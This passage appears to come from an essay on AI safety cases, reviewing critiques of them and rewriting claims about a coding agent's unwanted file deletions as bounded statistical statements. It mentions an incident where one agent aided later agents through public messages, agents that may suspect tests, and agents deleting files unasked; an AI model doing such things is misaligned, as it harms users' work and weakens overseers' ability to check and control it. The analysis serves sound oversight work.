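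They also note that when a company builds a product on someone else's model, the supplier may update the model without notice, and the safety case then describes a system that no longer exists. These differences don't excuse developers from the parts of safety engineering that don't depend on such regularity. A team can still list hazards and set an acceptable level of risk for a system that behaves unpredictably, and it has more reason to do so than for a predictable one.

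Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, sees a deeper obstacle in unsolved scientific questions that arise as soon as an engineer tries to define a highly capable AI system and the conditions in which it should be safe. A safety engineer first draws a boundary between the system and its environment. If the boundary is too narrow, some risks go unaddressed, and if it is too wide, the designer is responsible for things they can't control. The engineer then specifies the conditions for safe operation, known as the operational design domain, usually considering intended use but not deliberate attacks. Long argues that for highly capable AI, both steps raise open questions in agent foundations, a field of theoretical research into what agents are and how they pursue goals.

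In the July 2026 incident, one agent helped later ones through public messages. An engineer who drew the boundary around only the model, its tools and the test network would have missed those messages, but including the whole internet would have made the engineer's job impossible.

The conditions of use are just as hard to define. A carmaker can specify dry motorways in daylight, and the car can detect rain, but a general-purpose model accepts any text. Long's objection has less force for a narrower system. If a coding agent has access to one folder and no internet connection, a company can define the agent's boundary by listing its permissions, without a theory of agency.

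*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) opposes requiring a company to convince outside auditors, through a safety case, that a model will not cause harm or escape human control before deploying it, and to halt development if they are unconvinced. Westover's main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. The auditors would have to rely on judgement, and given strong pressure to continue, he expects them to approve models they shouldn't. Companies would then carry on as before with the auditors' approval.

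He also thinks that the policy has companies check for danger in the wrong place and too late. Criminals could steal a company's discoveries even if it never deployed a dangerous model. And a company that plans to stop just before its models become dangerous has to trust its ability to stop as well as its estimate of when the danger begins.

The evidence so far supports Westover's view about dangerous models. DeepMind based its argument on what Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't do, and METR agreed with Anthropic for a similar reason. Neither example shows how to argue convincingly that a model capable of causing a catastrophe is safe.

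There is still a good case for requiring developers to write these arguments down. Buhl and colleagues start from the principle that a developer should be able to explain why it thinks its system is safe enough. DeepMind's critics could test the premise about stealth against the CrowdStrike outage because DeepMind had stated it. METR could distinguish a model that is safe because it is weak from one that is safe because it is well behaved, which calls for different precautions. If a company publishes only its conclusion that the risk is low, outsiders can't check its reasoning.

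A requirement to write a safety case is compatible with most of Westover's objections, since he is attacking the use of approval to restrain companies. In the nuclear industry, the reactor stays off when nobody can produce a convincing case. If an AI company would also hold off, the absence of a good argument would itself prevent harm, but if it would go ahead anyway, Westover's prediction looks likely to come true.

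The written case may also become easier to fake. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* warns that AI can now produce documents that look coherent although nobody at the company understands them. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and their colleagues propose testing directly whether decision-makers can explain the argument, predict what would follow from it, and say which parts they don't understand.

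### Three claims about the coding agent, rewritten

Overstatement often starts with a good test result. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, an undated essay, describes a hypothetical charity whose AI agent handles donors' records and leaks nothing in 10,000 tests. The essay separates four claims someone might then make. The test results establish the first, that nobody saw a leak in those tests. They also establish the second, that the agent passed the evaluation, if the tests followed the agreed rules. For the third, that the agent will not leak in real use, they support only a leak rate below about one in 3,300 in situations like those tested. They can't establish the fourth, that the agent can't leak.

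The company with the coding agent might make similar mistakes. Its salespeople might promise that the agent "would never delete a file that nobody asked it to delete". Suppose their evidence is 30,000 test sessions without a detected failure, and a grader that caught nine in ten of the unwanted deletions that testers staged. The rule of three then gives a bound of one in 9,000, and the company could write:

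> In March we ran version 4.2 of the agent, in version 1.8 of the harness with its default permissions, on copies of 30,000 folders drawn at random from our users' sessions. Our grader, which catches about 90% of staged deletions, found no unwanted deletions. We claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 9,000 sessions of this kind ends in an unwanted deletion. The claim expires on 30 June, or as soon as we change the model, the harness or the permissions. It does not predict the result of any single session, or the rate for kinds of folder missing from our sample.

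The figure is still too low if real deletions are harder to spot than staged ones. The company should also report how often the agent suspected a test.

"The agent can't destroy your work" is a claim about the whole system, so an instruction to the agent to be careful does nothing to establish it. The model takes such an instruction into account, but nothing forces it to comply. An automatic backup gives the company something better to describe:

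> Version 1.8 of the harness copies the project folder every five minutes to storage that the agent has no permission to change. In March we deleted 3,000 test folders and restored every one. We claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one restoration in 1,000 fails. The claim covers version 4.2 of the agent with default permissions, and expires on 30 June, or earlier if we change any of these parts. You may lose up to five minutes of work. We do not predict whether the agent will delete your files. We do not back up files outside the folder, even if a symbolic link points to them.

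The company shouldn't multiply one in 9,000 by one in 1,000 and advertise a risk of one in nine million, because the two failures may share a cause. A full disk, for example, could lead a user to ask for a clean-up and also stop the harness from saving new copies.

The programmer may also see a message saying "our risk check shows that this session is safe". Suppose the company ran one million sessions in April, and the check left about 990,000 of them unflagged, five of which ended in an unwanted deletion. A more accurate message would be:

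> Version 2 of our risk check did not flag this session. In April, about 990,000 sessions with version 4.2 of the agent, version 1.8 of the harness and default permissions went unflagged. We know of five that ended in an unwanted deletion, about one in 198,000. For sessions like those in April, we claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 94,000. This claim expires on 30 June, or earlier if we change the agent, the harness, the permissions or the check. The rate is an average over unflagged sessions. We have not tested your folder, and we do not predict whether your session will end in an unwanted deletion.

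The bound is based only on deletions the company knows about, so the company also needs a way to find those that users never reported.
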